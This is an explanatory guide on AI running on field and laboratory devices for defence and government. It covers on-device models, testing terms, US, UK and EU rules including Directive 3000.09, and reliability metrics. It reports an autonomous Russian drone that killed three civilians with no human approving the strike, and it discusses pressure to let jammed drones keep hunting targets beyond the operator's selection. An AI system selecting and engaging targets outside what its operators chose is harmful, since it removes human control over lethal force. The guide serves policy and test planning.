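# AI on field and laboratory devices for defence and government: testing, human control and certification

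## What it means to run AI on a field or laboratory device

An edge device runs an AI model itself, at the place of use, without depending on a remote data centre. It can be a drone, a laptop, a hand-held chemical detector or an instrument on a laboratory bench. The model is a program whose behaviour comes from a large set of numbers, called parameters, which are fixed by training before the model is used. When someone uses a chatbot on a phone, by contrast, the phone usually sends the question over a network to a data centre, where computers run the model and send back the answer.

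Where the model runs affects who can notice its mistakes. A cloud provider can monitor one model across all its users and replace a bad version within hours. Nobody can do that for a detector in a basement with no signal, so most of the checking has to happen before deployment. The person holding the device then has to catch many of the remaining mistakes.

### Why the model goes on the device

FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues (2025), in *EdgeRunner 20B*, give two military reasons for running AI on the device itself. An enemy can destroy or degrade the data centre or the network that leads to it, and security rules keep classified material off public networks even in peacetime. They work for EdgeRunner AI, a US company that sells language models for soldiers' own computers, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the war in Ukraine supports the first reason.

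Kyiv jams both the satellite navigation and the radio control of Russia's Shahed attack drones, but on 2 December 2026 drones still struck the city centre. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* quotes a post by Serhii Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, explaining that the drones now rely on autonomous guidance, which needs neither signal. He described the resulting attacks as practically random. Stanovych (2026), in *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen*, reports his warning that a drone pushed off course hits whatever lies beneath it. Beskrestnov's account leaves open whether a model on these drones recognises targets or only steers. Either way, the drones are both militarily useful and dangerous because they can keep operating without a link.

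Secrecy matters more than jamming for work done indoors. Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026) built an assistant for Brazilian Air Force analysts who identify radars and antennas in reconnaissance photographs by comparing them with a technical manual. The analysts work on an air-gapped network, which has no outside connection, and the rules prohibit sending classified images across any external network, so they cannot use a cloud model. The offline system ran on a machine with a laptop graphics chip. It matched the human score of eight out of ten on a multiple-choice test about the manual, and took 7.1 minutes against a human average of 26.5. With four analysts and ten questions, the pilot shows little more than that such a system can run. The analysts had not yet worked with the assistant's help.

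The remaining reason to run AI on the device is delay, which matters more for some devices than for others. A drone flying at 20 metres a second travels 10 metres during a half-second signal round trip, which is enough to lose sight of a moving vehicle behind a building. Someone looking up a maintenance procedure can wait several seconds without any problem.

### What it costs

Every parameter takes up memory. The memory a model needs, in gigabytes, is roughly

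*M = N × b / 8*

where *N* is the number of parameters in billions and *b* is the number of bits that store each one. A model with eight billion parameters at 16 bits needs 16 gigabytes. Storing the same parameters at 4 bits, a technique called quantization, brings that down to 4 gigabytes, at some risk to accuracy that only measurement on the actual hardware can settle.

In 2026 NAVWAR, the command that buys the US Navy's information systems, asked industry for an offline assistant to coach sailors through new network software. Its call, *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Electronic Performance Support System (EPSS)*, lists "desired" limits of 8 gigabytes of storage, 6 gigabytes of memory and 30 watts of power on an ordinary processor. A single data-centre AI chip can draw more than twenty times that power. The eight-billion-parameter model fits when stored at 4 bits, leaving about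 2 gigabytes of memory for the text being processed and everything else the assistant needs. EdgeRunner 20B, with twenty billion parameters stored mostly at 4 bits, needs at least 10 gigabytes and does not fit. It is hard to tell how firm the limits are. When a bidder asked whether they were mandatory, the Navy replied that they were industry standards to treat as minimum requirements, but it also told bidders that limits would vary by platform and that it would consider other hardware.

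A smaller model generally knows less. Specialised training can make up for some of this. FitzGerald and colleagues report that EdgeRunner 20B matches GPT-5, a leading cloud model in 2025, on military questions. They compared the models on four sets of questions, at three settings for how long the model reasons. EdgeRunner 20B did significantly better in three of the twelve comparisons and significantly worse in two, with no significant difference in the other seven.

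A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that two models perform equally well. On the cyber operations test, which has only 142 questions, EdgeRunner's error rate at the medium setting was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but this still counted as a tie because the uncertainty was larger than the gap. On questions for combat medics at the highest setting, its error rate was about 1.7 times GPT-5's. The company also wrote or commissioned the tests, graded the answers with another AI model, and keeps the questions secret for national security reasons, although it invites US service members and civil servants to audit them.

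Engineers who run a cloud service can see all its traffic and spot a pattern of bad answers that no single user would notice. When the AI runs offline, that evidence stays on each device until somebody collects it. NAVWAR's call therefore requires tamper-evident logs of what users ask, what the assistant answers and which documents it drew on. Updates are also harder to deliver offline. The supplier must pack each one, including security patches, into a self-contained file that someone can carry to a machine with no network, so two copies of one product may run different versions for weeks.

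An adversary can also capture a device in the field, along with the model on it. Ukrainian specialists who recovered the small computer from a Russian drone found it unencrypted. They could view its stored terrain images, and they examined code that they said showed what the drone was meant to attack.

### The range of devices

That drone, at the armed end of the range, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, southern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the New York Times investigation, explains why Ukrainian experts believe that no human controlled its final approach. It had a camera but no antenna, transmitted nothing, and carried an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer that costs a few hundred dollars. The experts say an operator sent it to the petrol station, where it was to find its own target using a model trained to recognise propane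 tanks. The Insider reports that it failed to steer around a nearby building and never reached the tanks.

The evidence comes from one side of the war. The newspaper's reporters photographed the computers in two similar drones, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three Ukrainians does not appear in the article. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the experts believe these were the first deaths Russia has inflicted without a human in the loop, meaning no person approved the attack.

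Other armed drones leave more decisions to people. When Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025, operators picked the final targets on their screens, and the drones' software could adjust course and continue if the radio link dropped, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous in law or policy depends on details such as who picks the target and what the software can do without a radio link.

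Unarmed military tools include the Brazilian and US Navy assistants and software for querying sensor data. *Natural Language Interaction with Databases on Edge Devices* (Molek, Fronteddu and colleagues, 2025), written partly at the US Army Research Laboratory, describes tests of four models of two to eight billion parameters on a laptop. A user asks in plain English about an Army weather-sensing site with 13 towers, and the model turns the question into a database query, runs it, and puts the result into a sentence. All four models fetched the right information for at least five of seven test questions, one of which asked about a tower that does not exist. Seven questions are too few to rank the models, but the tests show that the method runs on a laptop anyone can buy.

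Civil agencies use edge devices too. US Customs and Border Protection operates solar-powered surveillance towers, made by the defence company Anduril, in remote areas along the Mexican border. A tower's radar detects movement, a camera turns towards it, and software distinguishes people and vehicles from animals before alerting an agent. Although the towers are unarmed, their errors can send armed officers to the wrong place or cause them to miss an injured traveller.

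Laboratory and hazard-detection instruments are often the smallest of these devices. Thermo Fisher's Gemini, a hand-held analyser for emergency and military teams, shines light on an unknown solid or liquid, records how the substance scatters or absorbs it, and compares the pattern, or spectrum, with a library stored on the instrument. Library matching is older than modern machine learning, but a trained model can do the same step. The instrument then has the model's tendencies, including giving confident answers about substances that were not in its training data.

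People in the industry call border towers and hazard detectors "defence-adjacent". The phrase has no legal meaning. Here it covers government devices outside the armed forces that share hardware, suppliers or hazards with military ones.

### Two invented devices

Two made-up examples will stand in for this range. Neither exists, and all their figures are illustrations.

The first is a hand-held chemical identifier for fire crews and military decontamination teams. It weighs two kilograms and has a laser, a sensor, 4 gigabytes of memory and a battery, but no radio. The user points it at a powder or liquid, and within 30 seconds a model names one of 300 substances or displays "no match". The worst error is a miss, when the sample is a nerve agent but the device shows a harmless substance or "no match". The crew then take off their masks. A false alarm empties a hospital or closes a railway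 station for an afternoon, and after several, the crew may stop trusting the device. The device can also name the wrong poison, and people then receive the wrong treatment.

The second is a small unarmed reconnaissance drone that recognises vehicles. It carries a daylight camera, a thermal camera and a 15-watt computer with 8 gigabytes of memory. Its model labels each vehicle it finds as armoured, military transport or civilian, and the drone sends the position and a cropped picture to its operator, or stores them when jamming cuts the link. If the model misses a tank, a patrol may come upon it without warning. If it labels a farmer's lorry as military transport, somebody else may fire on the lorry, even though the drone itself is unarmed.

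### Six words for checking

Suppliers and officials use six words, often loosely, to describe how such devices are checked. The example of the invented chemical identifier helps to show how their meanings differ.

*Verification* is checking whether the supplier built what the specification requires. If the specification requires an answer within 30 seconds at ten degrees below zero, an engineer puts the identifier in a cold chamber and times it. *Validation* is checking whether the finished device does the job its users need. The identifier could meet its specification and still fail validation, for example if the specification lists 300 pure substances but the powders that fire crews meet are nearly always mixtures.

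*Testing* means running the device under known conditions and recording what happens. It supplies evidence for both verification and validation, although engineers also verify some things by reading code or checking a design. *Assurance* is broader and includes both the evidence and the argument that justifies confidence in the device for a stated use. For example, a record of 990 correct answers from 1,000 samples is a test result. It becomes part of an assurance argument when someone explains why those samples resemble what crews will encounter and what the ten failures had in common.

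*Certification* is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product, organisation or person meets a stated standard, and its value depends on the standard. A laboratory might certify that the identifier will not ignite flammable gas, which is useful but does not show whether the model can recognise a nerve agent. *Authorisation* is a decision by an accountable official to accept the remaining risk and allow use. An official may authorise an uncertified identifier in an emergency, or refuse a certified one because the crews have had no training.

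These terms are easily confused. In June 2026, for example, EdgeRunner AI's *U.S. Navy Awards EdgeRunner IL6 Authority to Operate* described the Navy's decision as an accreditation "validating" the company's on-device platform. In the sense used here, the decision was an authorisation. It lets Navy programmes use the software with secret-level data in disconnected settings, as HSToday's *U.S. Navy Approves EdgeRunner AI for Sensitive Military Ops* explains. An authority to operate rests chiefly on a review of information security, so it does not establish that the model will correctly answer a medic's question about a wound.

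### Who does what

The *supplier* builds the device and usually knows most about its weaknesses. The *programme office* is the customer's team that writes the requirement, pays for the work and manages the product throughout its life. For the Navy's offline assistant, the programme office is PMW 160, which is responsible for tactical networks, and NAVWAR runs the purchase on its behalf. The supplier has a sale at stake and the programme office has a schedule to meet, so both have reasons to want the product to succeed.

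An *independent tester* answers to neither of them. One is needed in cases like EdgeRunner 20B, where the same company trained the model, prepared the questions and reported the score. The score may still be right, but outsiders have little evidence to check it against. The *authorising official* reads the evidence, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and signs the decision. This might be a chief fire officer for the chemical identifier, and a senior officer or civilian in the defence ministry for the drone.

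The *operator* uses the device and deals with the consequences of its errors. Operators differ widely in what they know. The Navy expects system administrators and maintainers, as well as ordinary operators, to use its assistant at sea and ashore, and some of them could diagnose a software fault. The tests also have to allow for operators who could not, such as a firefighter in a gas mask looking at a two-line display.

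## Working out which rules apply to a deployment

The rules for a device depend far more on its purpose and buyer than on the model inside it. The same vehicle-recognition model could run in a missile, a scout drone and a traffic camera, and each would come under different rules. A supplier or programme office can find the right ones by asking, in order, whether the device is a weapon that selects and engages targets without further human action, whether it is a national security system, whether it is a civil government use with serious effects on people, and which country is the customer. The United States has separate rules for weapons, national security systems and civil uses. Britain and the European Union draw these distinctions differently, so the customer's country can change the earlier answers.

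### Weapons under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets American policy on weapons that act by themselves. It replaced the first version, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Since September 2025 the department has also called itself the Department of War, so newer documents refer to a Secretary of War.

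The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. An *autonomous* weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An *operator-supervised* weapon is an autonomous weapon watched by a person who can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. A *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to attack only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software can still find possible targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target.

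Just Security roughly matches semi-autonomous weapons to a human in the loop and operator-supervised weapons to a human on the loop. But a fire-and-forget missile can count as semi-autonomous because a person chose the target before launch, even though nobody approves or watches its last seconds of flight.

The definitions also overlap, because a weapon is classed as autonomous by what it can do but as semi-autonomous by what people intend it to do. Anduril's Altius drones arguably fit both descriptions. Just Security explains that an Altius can carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The directive partly resolves such cases, since a weapon loses the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons if it has any mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A supplier who adds such a mode for a future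 customer may therefore change the weapon's category for its current customer.

A weapon may count as autonomous without using modern AI. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s without an operator selecting the specific radar, so Just Security describes it as arguably autonomous. The Russian drone that exploded in Zaporizhzhia would probably count too, if the Ukrainian experts are right that its operator chose the petrol station and left the drone to find a propane tank there.

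The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. It requires senior officials to approve them before formal development and again before fielding, with four exemptions:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base, or a ship or vehicle with people aboard, against attacks that are very fast or very numerous (a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles is the usual example);
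- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as a jammer that cuts a drone's radio link.

All of these exemptions except the one for semi-autonomous weapons cover only attacks on *materiel*, meaning equipment, so an autonomous weapon that selects people as its targets never qualifies. An exempt weapon is excused only from the senior approval. Its makers still have to test it, and its design still has to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

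The directive requires senior approval for an offensive autonomous weapon, and nothing in it prevents officials from giving that approval. Just Security goes further than the text supports, reading the directive as not currently authorising any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. It adds that the Pentagon has never directly denied deploying one.

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, mines, unexploded ordnance, unarmed platforms, or any system that is not a weapon. The invented reconnaissance drone is unarmed, so the directive does not apply to it unless a unit arms it, for example by attaching a grenade. The directive lists pointing out possible targets to an operator as a function of semi-autonomous weapons, so it covers the vehicle-recognition model inside a missile but not the same model doing the same job on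 an unarmed drone.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This is reasonable because, if the drone labels a farmer's lorry as military transport, the decisive mistake happens before any weapon is involved. But maps, messaging and much other ordinary software also feed into a decision to fire, and a definition wide enough to include the drone's model could overwhelm the officials who have to review all of it. A workable definition would need to separate software that proposes targets from software that only carries information about them.

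For weapons within its scope, the directive requires realistic testing of any AI but sets no pass mark. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* also notes the lack of specific testing protocols for AI. Some of the detail is supposed to come from the Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, a separate plan that AI in weapons must follow. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 29 of the plan's 64 efforts incomplete in April 2026. The office responsible had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and the council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Suppliers cannot comply with unwritten guidance, so it makes sense to agree in the contract which existing documents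 apply.

### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security describes a case close to the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation of enemy tanks that reconnaissance found 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have split up and taken cover. It is not obvious whether the drones may now search for the tanks one by one.

At launch the attack is semi-autonomous because an operator selected the formation, and the directive's glossary gives "a particular formation of enemy tanks" as an example of a specific target group. Just Security considers it unclear whether the attack is still semi-autonomous after the tanks scatter. It infers from the glossary's examples that "any armored vehicle" would probably be too broad a category, but the glossary explicitly excludes both general classes of targets and particular models of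 tank. The classification therefore depends on how a drone establishes that a tank is one of those the operator chose.

If the drone, or an aircraft feeding it data, has kept every tank in view since the operator's decision, the drone is still semi-autonomous. The group has changed shape but still has the same members, so the drone is attacking targets that a person selected.

If nobody tracked the tanks during the flight and the drone searches a set area for anything its model recognises as a tank, it is choosing among members of a class, which makes it autonomous under the directive. Limiting the search area does not change this, because the drone still decides which tank to hit.

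By then, the original selection may be of little use. A tank crossing country at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in 20 minutes, so the tanks could be anywhere in a circle of about 314 square kilometres, and other vehicles may have entered it. The directive accepts as semi-autonomous some munitions that lock on to a target after launch, but only if tactics maximise the chance that the seeker will find nothing except the selected targets. Tactics could plausibly meet that condition for a tight formation seen a minute ago, but this is much harder to defend for an area the size of a large city.

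In an intermediate case, the drone compares each tank with pictures taken when the operator selected the target, looking for matching damage or markings. A reliable match would preserve the link to the operator's choice. The directive does not specify how reliable the match would have to be, and tanks of the same model look very much alike from above.

It does require a weapon to break off an attack or get further input from the operator if it cannot finish within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended. With a working radio link, the drone can send back a picture and wait for an answer. Under jamming it can only break off, yet jamming is a main reason for putting the model on the drone. There will be commercial and military pressure to let the drone continue the attack.

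If the drone does carry on and searches for targets by type, it has an autonomous mode, and an attack on tanks fits none of the exemptions, so the programme would need senior approval. It would also be unclear, as Just Security notes, how far the commander who approved the original formation is to blame if the drones' attacks then break the law of war. A military service that is unsure of a weapon's category can ask the department's Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group for advice, and it is cheaper to ask before the engineers write the search software.

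### National security systems

If the device is not a weapon, or is only part of one, the next step is to determine whether it is a national security system. Under federal information-security law, a government information system qualifies, even if a contractor runs it, when it is used for intelligence, for code-making and code-breaking related to national security, or for command and control of military forces. Systems also qualify if they are an integral part of a weapon or hold classified information. The law includes systems critical to a military or intelligence mission as well, but not those used for routine administration such as payroll.

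EdgeRunner's software clearly qualifies when the Navy uses it with secret-level data. The Navy's planned assistant for network software is less clear, because coaching sailors through a tactical network could be critical to a mission or closer to routine training. The invented chemical identifier holds nothing classified, but an army decontamination team might depend on it to survive, and the army would have to decide whether that makes it critical to the mission. Whether a system qualifies determines which set of AI rules applies, and one set is currently much clearer than the other.

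The main policy for AI in national security work is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June. It applies to the "national security enterprise", made up of the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and any other agencies that use national security systems or "otherwise serve a national security role". That last phrase is broad enough that it could cover a border agency even if the equipment in question is not a national security system.

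Memorandum 11 requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. *Reliability* is the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. *Robustness* is the ability to maintain a level of performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. *Steerability* is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. This definition suits a language model better than a program that sorts vehicles into three types. *Controllability* is the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action "as needed".

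Controllability is the hardest of these to apply to an edge device. The only person who can monitor the chemical identifier during use is the firefighter holding it. Memorandum 11 sets no time limit on corrective action. A programme office could reasonably argue that a trained user and regular log collection are enough for a device that only gives advice, but the argument would be weaker for a drone that attacks.

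The memorandum "rescinds and replaces" its 2024 predecessor, National Security Memorandum 25, along with "associated guidance". AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, summarises the 2024 document as establishing governance frameworks for the use of AI. A companion framework prohibited some uses and set minimum safeguards for others it called high-impact. The memorandum appears to cancel that framework too, as "associated guidance", which would leave a gap until officials issue a replacement.

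Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the US privacy group EPIC, accuses the White House of supporting constitutional rights and privacy in words only. Memorandum 11 still requires testing, evaluation, validation and verification. But it leaves nearly all the content of those checks to documents that other officials had yet to write when the president signed it, so its effect on safety depends largely on those documents.

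Three of these documents matter most to someone fielding a device. The Secretary of War had until 3 September 2026 to issue an updated Directive 3000.09. By the same date, a committee on national security systems and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, had to issue a policy for governing AI in those systems. The Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence had until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI.

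As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, no updated Directive 3000.09 appears to be public. The 2023 text is therefore still the one to work from, though a programme office should confirm this with the department before committing to a design. Once the update comes, officials will have to review the directive every year.

It is unclear whether the governance policy has been published. The October deadline for the testing methods only required officials to send them to two White House advisers for review, at whatever level of classification was appropriate. Publication would follow only "where appropriate", so the methods could be finished and in use without most suppliers having seen them. For now, suppliers have one useful clue about the governance policy: Memorandum 11 calls for it to match the rules for civil agencies as closely as is appropriate. A supplier that meets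 the civil rules now is therefore unlikely to have wasted the effort.

Commentators agree less about where the weapons directive is heading. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), suggests that the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war, whereas Just Security calls for sharper definitions without an overhaul. Congress may also intervene, since a Senate panel has approved its own rules on autonomous weapons (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

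Crowell & Moring expects the memorandum's principles to become contract terms for suppliers. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, including the policy that no supplier may be able to disable a system the military depends on. Agencies can grant exceptions for up to a year at a time.

### Civil uses with serious effects on people

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that federal agencies more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. The main rules for uses outside national security systems are in OMB memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025. It covers the Department of Defense as well as civil agencies, so an ordinary office tool at the Pentagon can come under it.

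M-25-21 reserves its strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. It must then monitor the system, train its users, keep suitable human oversight, and give those affected a way to challenge a decision where appropriate. An agency that cannot meet the requirements must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

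The phrase "principal basis" is hard to apply, as the surveillance towers on the Mexican border show. When a tower raises an alert, an agent looks at the picture before sending anyone out, so the agency could argue fairly convincingly that the agent's judgement is the principal basis for what happens next. That argument fails when the software misclassifies an injured traveller as an animal, because no agent looks at the picture and the software's output is the only basis for doing nothing. An agency that considers only the alerts would underestimate the system's effect.

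M-25-21 also lists some uses that it presumes to be high-impact, including work with hazardous chemicals and biological agents. This presumption would very probably cover the invented chemical identifier if a federal emergency team used it. An agency can rebut the presumption in writing, but it would struggle to do so for a device that a crew uses to decide whether to keep their masks on.

However, M-25-21 binds only federal agencies, and most American firefighters work for cities and counties. A city fire department could buy the same identifier without doing any of this, subject to state law and the conditions of any grant that paid for it. A wrong answer would put the same people at risk in both cases, so a careful city buyer could ask the supplier for the test results and impact assessment that a federal customer would need.

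### Customers outside the United States

The UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 (November 2024), applies to AI across British defence, in offices as well as on operations, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. It covers both the invented reconnaissance drone and a language model that summarises maintenance records, although the level of scrutiny depends on the risk. A supplier whose unarmed product falls outside Directive 3000.09 should therefore not expect it to fall outside JSP 936. JSP 936 governs the ministry and reaches suppliers through their contracts, so it does not apply to a British fire service that buys the chemical identifier.

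The European Union's AI Act is a general law for products and services, but it excludes AI systems that a supplier sells, or a customer uses, *exclusively* for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the organisation is public or private. A drone that a company sells only to European armies is outside the Act, and each country's own defence rules apply instead.

The word "exclusively" greatly affects how the Act applies to dual-use products, which have both civil and military uses. The Act's introductory text covers the main cases, which the invented chemical identifier can illustrate. If its maker sells it only to armies, the Act does not apply. If the maker sells the same model to armies and fire services, the maker has to comply with the Act, though an army's own military use remains exempt. If an army lends a military-only identifier to a civil rescue service after a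 factory explosion, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. Whoever puts the device to civil use is then responsible for compliance, and may know very little about how the maker trained the model.

For a company with a single product line, it is usually simplest to design the product to comply with the Act from the start. The alternative is to maintain separate civil and military versions and test each one after every update.

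The Act's strictest obligations apply only to "high-risk" systems, which include the safety components of certain regulated products and a list of sensitive uses. Detecting people in border control is on the list, so a European border force that bought towers like the American ones would probably be using a high-risk system. Police and border work do not count as national security merely because they concern public safety. The identifier is harder to classify because identifying chemicals is not a listed use, so its status would depend on the product-safety laws that apply to it. The Act also excludes AI developed and used solely for scientific research, which matters for laboratory instruments.

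An American company that sells an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon abroad must follow both US rules and the buying government's. Directive 3000.09 requires such sales to go through the existing US checks on technology security and disclosure to foreign governments.

### Four devices classified

The table shows how these rules apply to the two invented devices and to two common types of equipment: an instrument that identifies unknown samples on a laboratory bench, and an offline language model that answers questions from manuals. All four are illustrations, and a change of user or purpose can change which rules apply to any of them.

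| Device | Directive 3000.09 (US weapons) | US national security system? | M-25-21 (other US federal uses) | JSP 936 (UK defence) | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-held chemical identifier (invented) | Outside: not a weapon | No for civil emergency teams; possibly for a military team, if critical to its mission | Applies to federal teams unless the device is a national security system; presumed high-impact. Does not bind city fire departments | Applies to military teams, not to fire services | Applies if the maker also sells it for civil use |
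| Reconnaissance drone (invented) | Outside while unarmed; inside once someone arms it | Almost certainly, in military use | Applies only if a federal agency flies it outside national security work | Applies | Excluded if solely military; applies to sales to police or border forces |
| Laboratory instrument | Outside: not a weapon | Only for classified, intelligence or mission-critical work | Applies in other federal laboratories; probably high-impact if it identifies hazardous agents | Applies in defence laboratories | Applies to civil sales, except for AI made and used solely for research |
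| Offline language model | Outside when it answers questions from manuals; inside if it becomes part of a weapon | Yes with classified data or in a mission-critical role; no for routine administration | Applies to other federal uses; high-impact if, for example, medical staff rely on its answers to treat patients | Applies | Excluded if solely military; applies if the supplier also sells it for civil use |

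## Setting operating limits and a reliability target

The rules that apply to a device rarely specify how reliable it must be, so the programme office has to decide in which conditions the device must work and how often it must be right in them. A reliability percentage means little unless it is tied to those conditions. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give the example of a target-recognition model that excels in clear weather but fails in fog.

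### Turning limits into test conditions

Operating limits, which engineers also call the operational design domain, are the stated conditions in which a device should work and in which testers have tried it. They include weather, terrain, lighting and the kinds of target. A good limit is one that a tester can measure and a user can recognise. "Visibility of at least two kilometres" is a good limit, unlike "all weather", because a tester can measure it and a drone operator can judge it roughly from a landmark.

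Some limits are easy to test, but users in the field cannot tell when they have been exceeded. A chemist can prepare a powder that is exactly 10% nerve agent, but a firefighter looking at a white powder cannot tell what share of it is dangerous. The table uses illustrative values to show how a programme office might turn four limits of the invented chemical identifier into tests.

| Condition | Test inside the limits | Test at the edge | Test outside, and the right response |
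|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature | 20°C | −10°C and 40°C | −20°C: a warning and no answer |
| Share of the dangerous substance | Pure, and half of a mixture | 10% of a mixture | 2% of a mixture: "no match", never the name of the harmless filler |
| Substance | Common entries among the 300 | Pairs with very similar spectra | A substance not on the list: "no match" |
| Container | Clear glass | Thick or tinted plastic | Metal tin: a request for an open sample |

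The last column is there because users will cross the limits, often without knowing it. Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide for American programme offices, calls for tests that stress a system to at least the limits of its expected use, and for some systems beyond them. The nerve agent in the 2% mixture may prove impossible to detect, since the spectrum of the surrounding sugar can hide a faint trace. In that case better engineering may not help, and the crew's training has to include a rule that a harmless reading alone is never enough reason to take off a mask.

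A supplier can make almost any device look reliable by narrowing its operating limits. A drone that only has to recognise vehicles at noon, over desert, in still air will score very well. The users should therefore set the limits, based on the missions they expect, before anyone has seen a test result.

### Ranking the errors

The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.100* (2024), a manual on test planning, requires a mission-based risk assessment. The assessment starts from the mission of the unit that will carry the device and identifies which faults and threats could make that mission fail, given the climate, terrain and enemy. Testers update it as the design and threats change. A companion assessment determines how much independent testing the device needs, based on factors such as its complexity, how sensitive the mission is to failures and how closely earlier tests resembled real operations.

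For the invented reconnaissance drone, which scouts ahead of a patrol, the assessment might compare three errors. If the model labels a tank as military transport, the patrol still knows that something hostile is there. If it labels a farmer's lorry as military transport, the operator may notice the mistake in the cropped picture. If it misses a tank, it sends the operator nothing to check, so this is probably the most serious error.

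If the same drone were instead used to find artillery targets near a village, the mislabelled lorry would rank highest, even though the model and its error rates are the same. A supplier cannot rank the errors alone, because the ranking depends on how the customer will use the output.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires test strategies for military AI to draw on both assessments and to adapt their measures to the mission. It focuses on models trained on labelled examples, such as the drone's, and excludes generative AI. A programme office buying an offline language model can borrow the method, but the manual contains no procedure for testing one. The guidance may change soon, as GAO reports that in March 2026 the department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

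### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Accuracy is the share of all answers that are correct. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate but useless.

Two other measures distinguish missed threats from false alarms. *Recall* is the share of real threats that the device catches, and *precision* is the share of its alarms that are real. Engineers can usually trade one for the other by changing the threshold of evidence at which the model raises an alarm. With a lower threshold, the device catches more threats but also raises more false alarms.

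A single score combining precision and recall can hide which of them is low. The most common, F1, is their harmonic mean and gives them equal importance. The Department of Defense points out that few real missions weight them equally, and that some levels of either are unacceptable however good the other is. An identifier with 60% recall and 100% precision has an F1 of 75%, and so does one with 100% recall and 60% precision. The first misses four in ten nerve agents, while the second catches them all but causes some needless evacuations.

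An average can also hide poor performance in one condition. Suppose the drone recognises 98% of vehicles by day and 83% at night. If four flights in five are by day, its average is 95%, but a unit that flies only at night should expect 83%.

The requirement should therefore set a separate figure for each important error in each important condition. For the identifier, it might require detection of at least 99% of listed nerve agents in mixtures at the edge of the temperature range, and cap false alarms on common household powders at 2%. These figures don't measure whether the device helps the crew do its job better. The think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance.

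### When most alarms are false

Suppose the identifier detects 95% of real threats and wrongly alarms on 2% of harmless samples, and that 1 sample in 1,000 is a threat. In 100,000 samples, the results would on average be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms are real, or about 4.5%. Harmless samples are so common that 2% of them far outnumber 95% of the threats. In general, if *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *p* the share of samples that are threats (the *base rate*), then

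*share of alarms that are real = d × p / (d × p + f × (1 − p))*

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on the base rate, *p*, which varies with the place rather than the device. At a suspected weapons laboratory where 1 sample in 10 is a threat, 84% of the same device's alarms would be real. A supplier who tests on equal numbers of threats and harmless powders would measure 98%. Although correct for the test, that figure would badly mislead a fire crew, so the requirement should fix the detection and false-alarm rates and state the base rate separately.

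A reading with no alarm, by contrast, becomes less reliable as threats become more common. At 1 threat in 1,000, about one such reading in 19,600 misses a threat. At the suspected laboratory, one in 177 does.

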